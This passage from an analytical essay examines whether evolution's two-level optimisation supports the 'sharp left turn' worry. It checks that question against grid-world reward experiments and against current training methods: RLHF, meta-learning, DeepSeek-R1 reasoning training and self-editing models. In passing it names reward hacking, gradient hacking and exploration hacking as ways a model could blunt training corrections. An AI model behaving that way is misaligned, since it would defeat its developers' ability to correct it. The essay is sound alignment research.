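where Φ is a score that the designer assigns to each situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor. If we ignore discounting, the agent gains points on reaching a promising place and loses them again on leaving, so it earns nothing by going round in circles. Adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The maze agent that touched a door over and over could not have profited from it.

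The rewards that won these searches work differently from strict shaping. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of shaping fades as the agent learns, while the foraging bird has to keep exploring for its whole life. Its taste for novelty is therefore a permanent part of what it pursues. The same seems true of the human enjoyment of sex, which doesn't fade once people understand how reproduction works.

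The searches could also have chosen a reward based directly on C, since the candidates included one. Evolution had no such option if, as Pope and Turner argue, genomes can't refer to concepts like genetic fitness. The experiments show that F can differ from C even without that obstacle. Pope expects AI developers to avoid the problem partly because they have more freedom than evolution in what they put into a reward, and this result weakens that reason. The grid-world experiments have little bearing on his main reason, which is that human values formed through learning on shaped rewards, so similar learning should be able to produce them again.

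### When the environment changes

Singh and colleagues scored their rewards on environments drawn from the same set they used in the search. They did not fix a reward and then change how the world works, so their experiments don't directly test Pope's prediction. But their published numbers are enough for a rough calculation.

Suppose that in the foraging world each new worm appears right where the bird has just eaten the last one. C now favours staying put and eating. Under the selected F, eating again and again in the same spot has a novelty of 0, so it earns 0.147 per step. A tour of all three corridors takes 16 moves, and each move comes round again only after 16 steps, which gives a novelty of 15/16 and a reward of

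0.989 × 15/16 ≈ 0.93

per step. A new bird learning under this F would therefore be expected to leave an endless supply of food and patrol empty corridors. The reward for eating alone, which had scored worst, would probably now be the better one, because a bird that got stuck at the food would be in the right place.

The same exercise has a different result for Hungry-Thirsty. Suppose thirst no longer prevents eating. An agent that stays at the food earns 1.0 for each step it is fed and thirsty. If it leaves for water, it goes hungry on the way and loses 0.05 for each step it is also thirsty. So it should stay, which C also favours. The thirst penalty is now pointless but does little harm, because even the smaller of the two rewards for being fed is more than 12 times the size of the penalty. In foraging, by contrast, the weight on novelty is almost seven times the weight on eating.

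These are calculations rather than experiments, but they suggest that how badly things go depends not only on having two levels but also on how strong the proxy is compared with the rest of F, and on which feature of the world changes. The calculations also assume that learners come to pursue F fairly faithfully, which is reasonable for such simple agents. But people often value things other than their inner reward, and the calculations don't show how this second gap, between reward and values, arises.

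Zheng and colleagues tested learned rewards under changed conditions. In one test they swapped left with right and up with down, and in another they added four diagonal moves. They also trained a different kind of learner on the same reward. The reward remained useful each time, because it depended on where the learner ended up and not on which action took it there. Two methods that passed on behaviour instead of a reward did badly when the actions were swapped, although one of them had done better than the learned reward when nothing changed.

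This is good evidence that a reward can still work after the learner's body and learning method change. But every test used a room with three objects whose values came from the same ranges as before, so the object that F had learned to penalise was still worth avoiding. Pope's prediction is about cases where something stops being useful but F still rewards it, and none of these tests included such a case.

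*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) simulates a population of agents that faces this kind of change, but the agents adjust their own rewards as they learn instead of keeping a fixed F. Survival is the only measure of success. The population gave up a behaviour that it had at first found rewarding but that later proved harmful. A person with a sweet tooth can't revise their inborn reward circuitry in this way.

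## Which features of evolution an AI training setup would have to share

The experiments above copied evolution's two levels, and their searches settled on rewards that differed from the criterion. None of them produced anything like the sudden rise in human abilities. In April 2023, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* set out what an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn by the same mechanism as the human one:

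1. Deliberately create an inner optimiser, and a very obvious one, whose loss function doesn't mention human values or objectives.
2. Give it roughly a billion times more optimisation than the outer optimiser gets.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or interventions from the outer optimiser.

Pope compares a training setup that splits resources so unevenly between its two loops to a car with landmines for hubcaps. He thinks it would be a terrible design even for a developer who cared only about the AI's abilities, because it wastes resources.

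### What Pope means by "inner loss"

The inner loss, F, is the signal that trains the learner, not what the learner ends up wanting. For example, a child with a taste for sweetness may grow up to love birthday parties, even though parties are not part of the inner loss.

"Human values" correspond to genetic fitness in evolution, so in a matching AI setup, the model's training signals wouldn't refer to what people want. Suppose a company wants household robots that customers like. It tries thousands of reward functions built from simple sensor readings, such as the amount of dust on the floor. It trains a new robot on each one and keeps the functions whose robots get the best reviews. Customers' preferences therefore determine which functions the company keeps, but no robot trains on those preferences. Training a robot directly on customer ratings would not meet Pope's condition, even if the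 robot came to pursue something other than what customers want.

Pope's condition is about the relationship between F and C, but critics have often read it as a claim about the learner's final values. One commenter on Pope's post objected that an AI's values could mention human values and still be dangerous. To be safe, the commenter argued, the AI would have to care about human values enough not to take over, and keep caring after thinking its own values through. That may well be true, but it doesn't bear on Pope's condition.

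### Whether anyone has to build it deliberately

In October 2023, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* addressed every item on the list. Mowshowitz objected to the word "deliberately" and also to "obvious", since "physics does not care what is obvious". He suggested that GPT-4 already contains optimisers that nobody set out to create, because it simulates people to predict what they write, and people pursue goals.

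These simulated people don't count as inner optimisers in Pope's sense, because they are products of training, not the process that does the training. When Pope explained this, Mowshowitz conceded that he was probably still confusing the two.

His objection still holds without the example, though. He later added that evolution does nothing deliberately, so requiring deliberate design makes the AI case less like evolution. This seems right, because the mechanism doesn't depend on intention. The word "deliberate" makes sense only as a prediction that developers wouldn't create such a structure by accident.

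Pope suggests that developers can check whether they have created an inner optimiser by accident by looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer optimiser acts. One of his defenders said it matters that an inner optimiser would be obvious, because developers who can see one can also change how much it runs. The check would work well for a second set of parameters with its own update rule, but it would miss a network that learned by changing its internal activity while its parameters stayed fixed. It would also miss a second learner that ran only a thousand times faster than the first.

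### Why a billion

The billion figure comes from comparing a lifetime of brain updates with a single step of selection. Mowshowitz found the number arbitrary and asked why it wouldn't be enough for the inner optimiser to be better at whatever kind of optimisation matters. He also complained that Pope seemed to count only the optimisation that developers apply explicitly and on purpose.

The size of the ratio does matter for abilities. Suppose that an inner learner makes N updates for every outer step, that it passes a fraction s of what it learns to the next learner, and that an update is worth the same at both levels. Each generation then passes on as much learning as

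s × N

outer steps would provide. Pope's figures for humans make this about 126,000. He contrasts them with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a two-level method that searches for a good starting point from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. It used between 10 and 40 times as much computing power in the inner loop as in the outer one. If we use computing power as the measure instead of updates, N is at most 40, so s × N can't exceed 40 even if learners pass on everything. If they passed on 1 part in 10,000, as Pope assumes for humans, it would be 0.004. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's computation. Pope takes such results as a sign that developers have little reason to build very lopsided systems.

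However, Mowshowitz is right that nothing special happens at a billion, since the formula has no threshold there. A million inner updates per outer step, with 1% of the learning passed on, would give a factor of 10,000. Pope is also right that the ratio limits how large a jump this mechanism can produce.

A large ratio isn't enough either. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* guessed that meerkats that inherited everything their ancestors had learned would live much like ordinary meerkats and be perhaps 30% better at it. If so, the jump also depends on learners being able to use the knowledge they inherit, and the commenter doubted that this ability rose smoothly as human ancestors evolved.

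For goals, a very small ratio can be enough. In the food example, a child who had eaten fruit for years would have an estimate of almost 5 for it, but would still prefer sweets after tasting them twice, because two tastes bring the estimate for sweets to 6.75. The reward that Zheng and colleagues trained came to favour the key even though the outer loop adjusted the reward after every five inner updates.

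Another of Pope's critics argued that he was counting the wrong thing. The critic thought gradient descent was a much less efficient optimiser than intelligent thought, so once a model starts gaining knowledge by thinking, it may improve faster than training can change it, however many steps each takes. The critic pointed to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the information in its prompt without changing its parameters. Pope answered that his figure of a billion didn't refer to thinking. He also doubted that in-context learning is that much faster than gradient descent, and put the two within about a factor of ten of each other.

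So the critic was describing a different route to a sudden gain, in which a trained model improves by thinking. Pope's ratio shows that the human case, as he explains it, is not an example of this route, but it doesn't show that the route is impossible.

### Whether weak supervision would do

Evolution doesn't intervene when a person starts to learn something that will lower their fitness. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes the brain as running almost completely unsupervised. After a lifetime of learning, selection acts on a single noisy signal, whether the organism reproduced.

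Mowshowitz thought Pope's condition was stricter than necessary, because the inner optimiser can diverge from the outer one whenever the outer one lacks effective control over it. He pointed out that selection does act on culture. For instance, monastic forms of religion are bad for reproduction, and he thought this limited how large they could grow. Selection also shaped culture more effectively in the past, when culture changed slowly.

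These remarks are compatible with Pope's. Pope describes a single lifetime, during which selection corrects nothing, while Mowshowitz describes many lifetimes, over which selection corrects a little and does so late. Taken as a whole, evolution is an example of weak supervision, and it still produced people who use contraception. This makes it hard to argue that an AI setup would have to lack supervision entirely to produce a similar result.

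The commenter who raised the efficiency of thought also proposed a weaker version of the condition. The inner optimiser doesn't have to run freely, because either of two things would be enough:

- It runs so much faster than the outer optimiser that corrections arrive too late.
- It makes the corrections ineffective. A model might behave during training in a way that steers how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Or it might avoid trying certain actions, so that training never gets the chance to reward them, which they call exploration hacking.

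Pope replied that he had included the condition to reflect that evolution took no corrective action. AI developers, by contrast, can choose how many steps a model runs between checks, and they can intervene whenever they like.

This is a good answer to the worry about speed, as long as developers do check, but it doesn't address the worry about ineffective corrections, because frequent checks help only if they find something. Suppose developers check a model every 1,000 steps, and each check has a 10% chance of revealing a bad goal. On average, they will need ten checks, or about 10,000 steps, to notice it. If the checks have no chance of revealing the goal, doing them more often won't help. The agent that learned to go to red objects would pass every check in mazes where all the doors are red, without trying to hide anything.

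The disagreement is therefore partly about how much supervision future AI systems will have. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, partly reconciles the claim that abilities generalise further than alignment with the claim that alignment generalises further, by noting that the two sides assume different amounts of AI autonomy and supervision. People who expect a model to be retrained whenever it misbehaves will find Pope's answer convincing, while those who expect a system to keep learning by itself, with only occasional checks, will think that it resembles evolution in the way that matters.

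### How close the parallel has to be

Pope stressed in his reply to Mowshowitz that the list doesn't cover inner misalignment in general, or even every way a sharp left turn could happen. He also pointed out that fast progress alone isn't a sharp left turn, because alignment has to fail as well.

Mowshowitz thought that he and Pope disagreed about how closely AI training must parallel evolution for the human case to be informative. Pope wanted a very close parallel and Mowshowitz didn't, and neither could understand why the other took such an extreme position. Mowshowitz accepted that Pope had never said misalignment requires all three conditions, but he couldn't see why the parallel would fail without a factor of a billion.

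Two other exchanges show the same disagreement. Pope thinks AI progress could become very fast through AI systems doing AI research or seeking out new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz found both highly analogous to human culture, since people also work out how to train other people and prepare special material for teaching their children. Pope judged the similarity low for AI research and moderate for new training data. He added that one should estimate the risk from what causes what in each case, not from the degree of similarity.

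In the other exchange, a commenter accepted Pope's conditions and argued that the world already meets them. The commenter treated the whole AI industry as the outer loop, in which companies copy and fund the methods that do best on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). In this picture, each training run is an inner optimiser that somebody deliberately created, often with a loss that doesn't mention human values. It does billions of times more optimising than the industry's slow copying of good ideas, and at least some companies let it finish before they test the result carefully.

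Pope gave two reasons for not worrying about this. First, the human jump came from a sudden increase in usable optimisation, and he doesn't expect any developer to get between 100,000 and a billion times more computing power than everyone before it. Second, the industry selects for things like benchmark scores and funding, which we wouldn't want AI systems to pursue, so it would be good if they were misaligned with those goals. The commenter called the first reason a straw man, because a new algorithm could make one training run much better than all earlier ones without such an increase in computing power. Pope agreed that other causes of sudden jumps were more likely, but said they weren't the mechanism behind the human jump.

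Pope's first reason works only if the parallel has to include the cause of the jump. His second reason is sound but limited, because a system that doesn't care about benchmarks may not care about people either. The conclusion also depends heavily on where one draws the levels. Another reader has asked whether training models to reason at length now comes close to meeting the conditions.

Another critic said that Pope had defined the sharp left turn too narrowly. In Nate Soares's original argument, the danger begins when AI systems reach roughly human-level abilities and can reflect, deceive and have insights that nobody has had before, whatever method got them there and however much optimisation each level received. Pope answered that his post was about exactly the case in which something other than gradient descent produces the gain. That is true, but the critic's point remains. If human-level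 ability is dangerous for reasons of its own, a list of evolution's features can show at most that human history is not evidence for the danger, not that AI will avoid it.

### What each feature contributes

Pope's explanation of the human case also relies on two features that aren't on his list. Evolution discards each learner at death and trains new ones in environments that keep changing.

One commenter tried to design a neural network with the same kind of untapped resource, and the design shows how learning gets discarded. Some of the network's parameters, which stand for DNA, change about a billion times more slowly than the others, which stand for the brain. From time to time, a reset wipes everything the fast parameters have learned, and the slow ones shift slightly. A sharp left turn would begin when some of that learning started to survive the reset. The commenter agreed with Pope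 that real AI training doesn't look like this.

AI developers do discard learners in one sense, because they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope thinks that this wastes far less than death does, since each leading model uses so much more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

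of what the newest one used, or about 11%. Recovering all of that work would hardly produce a leap. In evolution, by contrast, Pope estimates that the discarded learning was vastly greater than what selection had accumulated.

The table below covers whether each feature is necessary for each of three outcomes. It includes any mechanism for proxy goals, but only the mechanism Pope describes for the sudden gain in ability, since other causes of that gain might need none of these features. "Argued" means that Pope or one of his critics makes the claim, and "inferred" means that it follows from the examples and experiments discussed so far.

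| Feature | Sudden capability gain | Proxy goals | Proxy goals going uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inner reward F | Not needed (inferred) | Needed only for evolution's route (argued) | Usually needed if the learner keeps training (inferred) |
| Large ratio of inner to outer learning | Needed (argued), though not a billion (inferred) | Not needed (inferred) | Not needed, but can make correction too late (argued) |
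| No correction by the outer loop | Not needed (inferred) | Not needed (inferred) | Weak or late correction is enough (argued) |
| Learners discarded | Needed (argued) | Not needed (inferred) | Not needed (inferred) |
| New environment | Not needed (inferred) | Not needed for them to form (inferred) | Usually needed for them to do harm (inferred) |

A separate F isn't necessary for a sudden gain, because learners trained directly on C could also begin to pass on what they had learned. Its effect on proxy goals is disputed. Pope attributes human values to the two levels, but the commenter who questioned his conditions expected similar failures if evolution had selected behaviour directly. Pope strongly disagreed, saying that selecting behaviour directly would be a crude version of gradient descent, and that evolution turned out differently because genes mostly specify how an animal learns,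 while a network's parameters can specify particular behaviours. The red doors example shows that a system with one level can learn a proxy, but not how often this happens or how serious it is.

A separate F matters most once things have gone wrong, as the food example shows. Suppose the child's reward were nutrition itself, which is −1 for sweets. Three tastes would take the child's estimate for sweets from 0 to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, while the estimate for fruit would still reach 4.375. The child would soon avoid sweets, even without selection. But because F is actually sweetness, more learning makes the problem worse. The same applies to an AI model that continues to train after release. Further training on what its developers want tends to repair a bad proxy, unless the model avoids the experiences that would correct it, whereas further training on a stand-in can entrench the proxy.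 Neither effect occurs in a model whose parameters no longer change.

Proxies can form even when the rules of the environment stay the same, as the foraging bird's taste for novelty did. The outer loop tends to select against proxies that hurt performance in the training environment, so serious harm usually arises only after the environment changes. The harm lasts if the environment changes faster than the outer loop can respond.

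Pope explains the human leap in ability mainly by the billion-to-one ratio and the discarding of learners, but proxy goals can arise without either. Pope also treats the leap and proxy goals as separate outcomes. The absence of such a ratio in AI training is therefore a good reason not to expect a leap like the human one, but it gives little reason to expect that a model will have learned the right goals.

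In humans, the two outcomes were connected. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* argues that only a loose set of proxy goals, such as hunger and lust, tied human behaviour to fitness, and that these goals were too weak to steer learning once it began accumulating across generations. Culture also kept changing the environment faster than selection could respond. AI developers could recreate this last condition, without a large ratio or discarding anything, if they put models into new situations faster than they can find out how the models behave there.

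## Checking present training methods against those features

Pope drew up his list in April 2023, when developers trained language models mostly by next-word prediction and then adjusted them with human feedback. Since then, developers have begun training models to reason at length, and researchers have built models that write some of their own training data. For each method, we can ask whether the learner trains on a reward of its own (F), how much it learns between steps of the outer loop, whether anything corrects it between those steps, and whether the process discards what it learned. A change of environment doesn't distinguish the methods, because every model eventually meets situations that weren't in its training.

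### Next-word prediction and human feedback

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads text and predicts each next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a base model with 671 billion parameters that learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Gradient descent directly reduces the loss on each token, so pretraining has no separate F and no inner loop. It corrects the model continually and keeps what the model has learned. Designers rarely want a model that only predicts web pages, but this gap between the loss and what they want can arise with a single level.

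After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF doesn't have two levels just because two networks learn, since nothing selects the reward model by how the language models trained on it turn out. The reward model also refers to what people prefer, which Pope's first condition rules out. The robot company in the earlier example kept the sensor-based rewards that produced well-reviewed robots, whereas RLHF trains the language model on predicted reviews.

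A predicted review is still a stand-in for a real one and can differ from it. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, which another language model compared instead of people. It used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in one stage of training, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. As with the sweet tooth, further training on the stand-in could make things worse. But DeepSeek's developers noticed the problem and limited the number of steps, which natural selection can't do during a lifetime.

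*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean how much an inner learning process can do before the outer one corrects it, and suggests that RLHF on every output leaves very little slack. That seems right about the timing of corrections, but they can still miss any fault that the reward model doesn't detect.

### Meta-learning and the cost of lopsided training

Some methods have two levels of learning by design. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy, while meta-reinforcement learning learns all or part of the learning algorithm (*Discovering Temporal Structure*, 2025). Its outer loop adjusts the algorithm, and its inner loop uses the algorithm to learn a policy.

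In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope's main argument against expecting anything like evolution here is that training one big model is the best known way to turn a fixed amount of computing power into ability. Architecture search instead trains a network with each of many designs, compares the results and discards most of the networks. If a developer splits the computing power evenly between a million designs, each network gets a millionth of it.

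Developers can also tune their methods on small models first. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Training even the largest of these 1,000 times would use only as much computing power as the final run, and Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning used that much.

His example of an explicit two-level method is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as its outer one. For each task, the inner loop begins at a shared starting point θ and makes a few updates of the form

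θₘ = θₘ₋₁ − α∇L_S(θₘ₋₁)

where L_S is the loss on the examples provided for learning the task. The outer loop then tests the adapted networks on other examples from the same tasks, with loss L_Z, and moves the starting point:

θ ← θ − η∇ΣL_Z(θₘ)

The sum runs over the tasks. The later work that Pope cites for cutting back the inner loop is by Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*. They suspected that the outer loop was already finding features that suited new tasks, leaving the inner loop little to do. So they let the inner loop change only the network's last layer, both in training and in testing, and compared accuracy on image recognition tasks:

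| Task | Full inner loop | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kinds of handwritten character, one example each | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| 5 kinds of photograph, one example each | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| 5 kinds of photograph, five examples each | 63.1% | 61.5% |

This supports Pope, but he slightly overstates the result. Each training step became 1.7 times faster, so it took about 41% less time. If the inner loop had used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, removing nearly all of the inner loop should have saved much more. Running time is only a rough guide to computing power, but "most of the inner loop's updates" would be a safer description than "most of its compute". Pope adds that the inner loop can be removed entirely, but Raghu and colleagues did so only at test time, on networks that had trained with it. When they trained networks on many tasks without adapting to each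 one, the resulting features did worse than random ones.

MAML also lacks a separate F, since both loops use the same kind of loss on different examples. Its ratio of updates is small, and the ratio is even smaller in some newer methods. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a meta-gradient method in which the inner loop makes one update with a coefficient held fixed, and the outer loop then uses the result to adjust the coefficient.

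DiscoRL, a method for learning reinforcement learning algorithms that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, matches evolution more closely. Its outer loop trains a "teacher" network, which takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces the agent's training targets. New agents replace old ones after a set lifetime, but the teacher remains. So the method has a separate F of a kind, and it discards its learners.

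In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) repeated the procedure on a much smaller scale, with randomly generated games. Agents lived for between 100,000 and 1 million steps, compared with 20 million to 200 million in DiscoRL. Each batch of training data included 280 new steps, so at one update per batch the longest life would contain about 3,600 updates. But the teacher can change during an agent's life, and the two loops used similar amounts of experience. Training the agents took 181.8 million steps and assessing them for the teacher's updates took 43.0 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1.

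The trained teacher outperformed an untrained one on all 26 games Gaspard tested, although a standard hand-designed algorithm still beat it on most of them. DiscoRL's larger effort produced a more competitive rule, so two-level training can be worthwhile, especially when developers can reuse its result to train many later agents. This weakens any claim that developers will avoid two-level methods altogether, but it is consistent with Pope's narrower claim that they have little reason to let an inner loop use vastly more resources than an outer one.

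### The dispute over long chains of thought

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which became common after Pope wrote, is the harder case for his argument. A chain of thought is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In this method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely.

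A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* called this a trend towards bi-level optimisation and asked whether it made evolution a decent analogy after all. The commenter thought very long chains of thought on hard problems were "pretty much meeting these conditions". The chain of thought would be the inner process and the parameter update the outer step. A model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again many times before its parameters are updated.

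The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows why the comparison with evolution is tempting. Its reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Neither part concerned human values, and DeepSeek deliberately put no constraints on the reasoning itself. As training went on, the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and look for alternative approaches, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do.

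The reader the commenter had asked disagreed, pointing to two differences. First, training can use what the chain contains, while evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. Second, the model isn't reset after each chain, so it keeps the representations of human values it acquired earlier. The reader added that Pope could also object to the first condition, because the model doesn't start with random parameters.

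The training algorithm shows how the first difference works. For each problem, DeepSeek's model writes 16 attempts, and attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. The equivalent in evolution would be for the children of successful parents to be born with a little of what their parents had worked out.

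However, training uses the content of a chain without evaluating its individual steps. If a correct attempt contains a pointless or objectionable step, that step gets the same positive score as the rest, because the reward depends only on the answer and the format. The commenter is right that the supervision resembles evolution's in this respect, since a whole chain gets a single score, as a whole life does in evolution.

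Developers can add other reward signals. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, they rewarded chains of thought for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. They also used a safety reward model that assessed both the reasoning and the answer, while the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary. Developers therefore choose how closely to supervise the reasoning, and supervising it can make the model perform worse. The reader who replied to the commenter thought that training on the chain of thought was a bad idea for reasons that don't depend on evolution, so more supervision of this kind isn't obviously better.

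The reader also expected developers to move away from readable chains of reasoning, since human language isn't the best way to represent every problem. Training might still be able to act on reasoning in another form, but people would find that reasoning much harder to read and judge.

The second difference is also real. Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates started from the parameters left by the previous one, and the first started from a model already trained on trillions of tokens. When a chain of thought ends, the model loses the text in its context but keeps its parameters, whereas in evolution an organism that dies loses its parameters too.

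It is less clear how the retained knowledge affects the model's goals. Turner argues that the genome could not attach a reward to a learned concept because it had no information about where the brain would store that concept. A pretrained model already has many human concepts when reinforcement learning begins, so a reward that refers to them can act on representations the model already has. But a model can represent human values without pursuing them, just as understanding genetic fitness hasn't made people today want it.

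### Tokens per chain and tokens per update

The commenter's case also depends on how much thinking happens between updates. DeepSeek published enough settings for R1-Zero to calculate an upper limit. Each update used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so 512 chains in all:

| | Up to step 8,200 | After step 8,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain allowed | 32,768 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Chains per update | 512 | 512 |
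| Most tokens per update | 16,777,216 | 33,554,432 |

The two counts differ by a factor of 512. If anything here corresponds to a lifetime, it is a single chain, because a chain builds on its own earlier steps but can't draw on the other 511, much as an animal can't learn from lives it has no contact with. The tokens per update correspond to everything a generation learns before selection acts on it.

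Pope's figure of 1.26 billion brain updates is for one person, so we should compare it with one chain:

1,261,440,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 38,500

A human generation has about 38,500 times as many steps as even the longest chain allowed in the first phase, or about 19,000 times as many after DeepSeek doubled the limit. The factor is also about 38,500 when 512 people are compared with the 512 chains in a training update, since those people would make about 646 billion brain updates in a generation. Dividing one person's brain updates by the tokens in a training update would give only 75, because it compares one person with 512 chains.

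Typical chains were shorter than the limit. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model using hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem. The mathematical examples that DeepSeek later collected for fine-tuning averaged 6,094 tokens, but they are only a guide because they came from a different stage and had been filtered. At that length, one update would use about 3.1 million tokens, and a human generation would have about 207,000 times as many steps as a chain.

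These figures treat a token as equivalent to a brain update, which favours the comparison with evolution. A brain update changes the brain's connections, while a token only adds to the text the model is working from. If the brain's learning rule corresponds to gradient descent, as Pope argues, then a lifetime corresponds to the whole training run, and the 10,400 parameter updates are the inner steps. The developers who choose the algorithm and the reward would then be the outer loop, and the ratio would still be far below a billion.

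DeepSeek also generated chains in larger rounds than the table suggests. In each round, the model wrote 8,192 attempts, which DeepSeek split into 16 batches for 16 updates. The model could therefore write up to 268 million tokens, or 537 million after DeepSeek doubled the limit on chain length, before it wrote anything with updated parameters. This affects how quickly corrections show up in its behaviour, but not the length of any individual chain.

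Models that use tools give similar numbers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a setup that allows a context of 30,000 tokens and up to 60 tool calls, with 8 attempts at each problem. If its batch of 32 means 32 problems, the limit is

32 × 8 × 30,000 = 7,680,000

tokens per update. One attempt is about as long as one of R1-Zero's, but the agent may act dozens of times before it receives a score.

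Long reasoning has therefore made AI training somewhat more like evolution. In pretraining every token gets its own score, while R1-Zero could write more than 32,000 tokens before getting a single score. This also counts against part of Pope's efficiency argument, because the extra reasoning helped. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and both its accuracy and the length of its responses jumped when DeepSeek doubled the token limit. Developers will evidently let a model do a lot between updates if that makes the model better.

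But DeepSeek said it had not used much reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. Developers wait longer for a score when the inner process runs longer, so they have a reason to keep episodes short or find ways to score them partway through.

The length of a chain also doesn't measure how much learning the process throws away, which Pope's explanation of the human leap depends on. A commenter on *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* imagined training an AI whose copies couldn't share their notes and reasoning, and then letting them share. This would be closer to the arrival of culture than a longer chain would be, because in the formula s × N, sharing raises s, the fraction of learning that gets passed on, while a longer chain raises N. A model might gain a lot from sharing notes if it loses nearly all of what is useful in its chains, but it would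 gain little if it already learns most of that through training.

### Models that write their own training data

Most models' parameters stop changing once training ends. Test-time training is an exception, in which a model temporarily updates its parameters for the input it has just received. These updates can help with that input but don't carry over to later ones.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, went further and trained a model to write the material for its own updates. Their method, SEAL, has an inner and an outer loop:

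1. The model receives a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of things that follow from the passage.
2. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop rewards the original model for self-edits that produced better answers, and the next round starts from the original, not from the copy.

This method resembles evolution more than long reasoning does, although nobody designed it to. The copy trains on predicting the text of the self-edit, so its F differs from the outer criterion, which is correct answers. The outer loop scores the self-edit only by the trained copy's answers, then discards the copy.

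The ratio, however, is tiny. In the passage experiment, each round tested 5 self-edits for each of 50 passages, so 250 copies trained briefly for every step of the outer loop. Each test took 30 to 45 seconds, so running all 250 in sequence would take about two to three hours. Zweiger and colleagues list this computing time among the method's limitations. Each copy also starts with all the original's knowledge, so discarding it loses only what it learned from one passage.

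Two rounds raised accuracy to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% for training on the passage alone and 46.3% for training on material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. On a small set of visual puzzles, chosen so that the model could solve them with the right settings, the success rate was 72.5% with the trained self-edits and 20% without that training.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried keeping each update instead of discarding it, as they gave the model one passage after another. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. So in this system, keeping the updates did not produce a gain from learning that had previously been thrown away. It might do so in a system that forgot less, and they suggest ways to reduce the forgetting.

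The outer criterion also needs questions with known answers for every passage. The paper suggests letting the model write its own questions, which would make the method usable on far more text but would also give the model some control over the test its updates have to pass.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had already described a related method in which a model writes new instructions, answers them, judges its own answers and trains on those judgements. Training starts from a small amount of human data, but the judge then changes along with the model. In standard RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, so developers can at least study a fixed target. A changing judge can improve, as intended, or its mistakes can shape the next model, which then becomes the judge.

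Pope considers self-refined training data riskier than AI research on architectures, because a model gets its values mostly from its data. But he thinks the immediate effect is manageable, since training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He is less confident about the long-term effects of training each model on the output of the last. He also expects a limit to what a model can gain this way without new data from experiments, so he doesn't expect there to be an enormous unused resource like the one he thinks caused the human leap.

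This is reasonable as a claim about abilities. For goals, the worry is that less of the process depends on human judgement with every round. SEAL doesn't have this problem as long as people supply the questions and answers. A model that writes its own lessons and tests and marks its own answers could have it, even if it learned very slowly.

### AI systems that help design the next model

AI systems that work on AI research take over parts of the outer loop that human developers have always run. An inner step is one update in one training run.

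Pope expects any sudden speed-up from this to come around when AI contributions exceed human ones, but he argues that it wouldn't repeat the human case. Human brains changed little while culture developed rapidly, and people have never been able to redesign their own brains, so nothing in human history resembles a system that improves the design of its successor. He concludes that we should look at evidence from AI development instead.

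As evidence, he compares eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in ability, which makes 88 pairs. He doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. For example, if developers change a model's architecture so it can look things up in a database, they may have to adjust RLHF's settings and keep track of an extra component, but he expects RLHF to go on working. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. The people behind these advances weren't trying to keep the techniques working, so he thinks developers who tried could do better. He also proposes choosing pairs at random and measuring how much the advance interferes with the technique.

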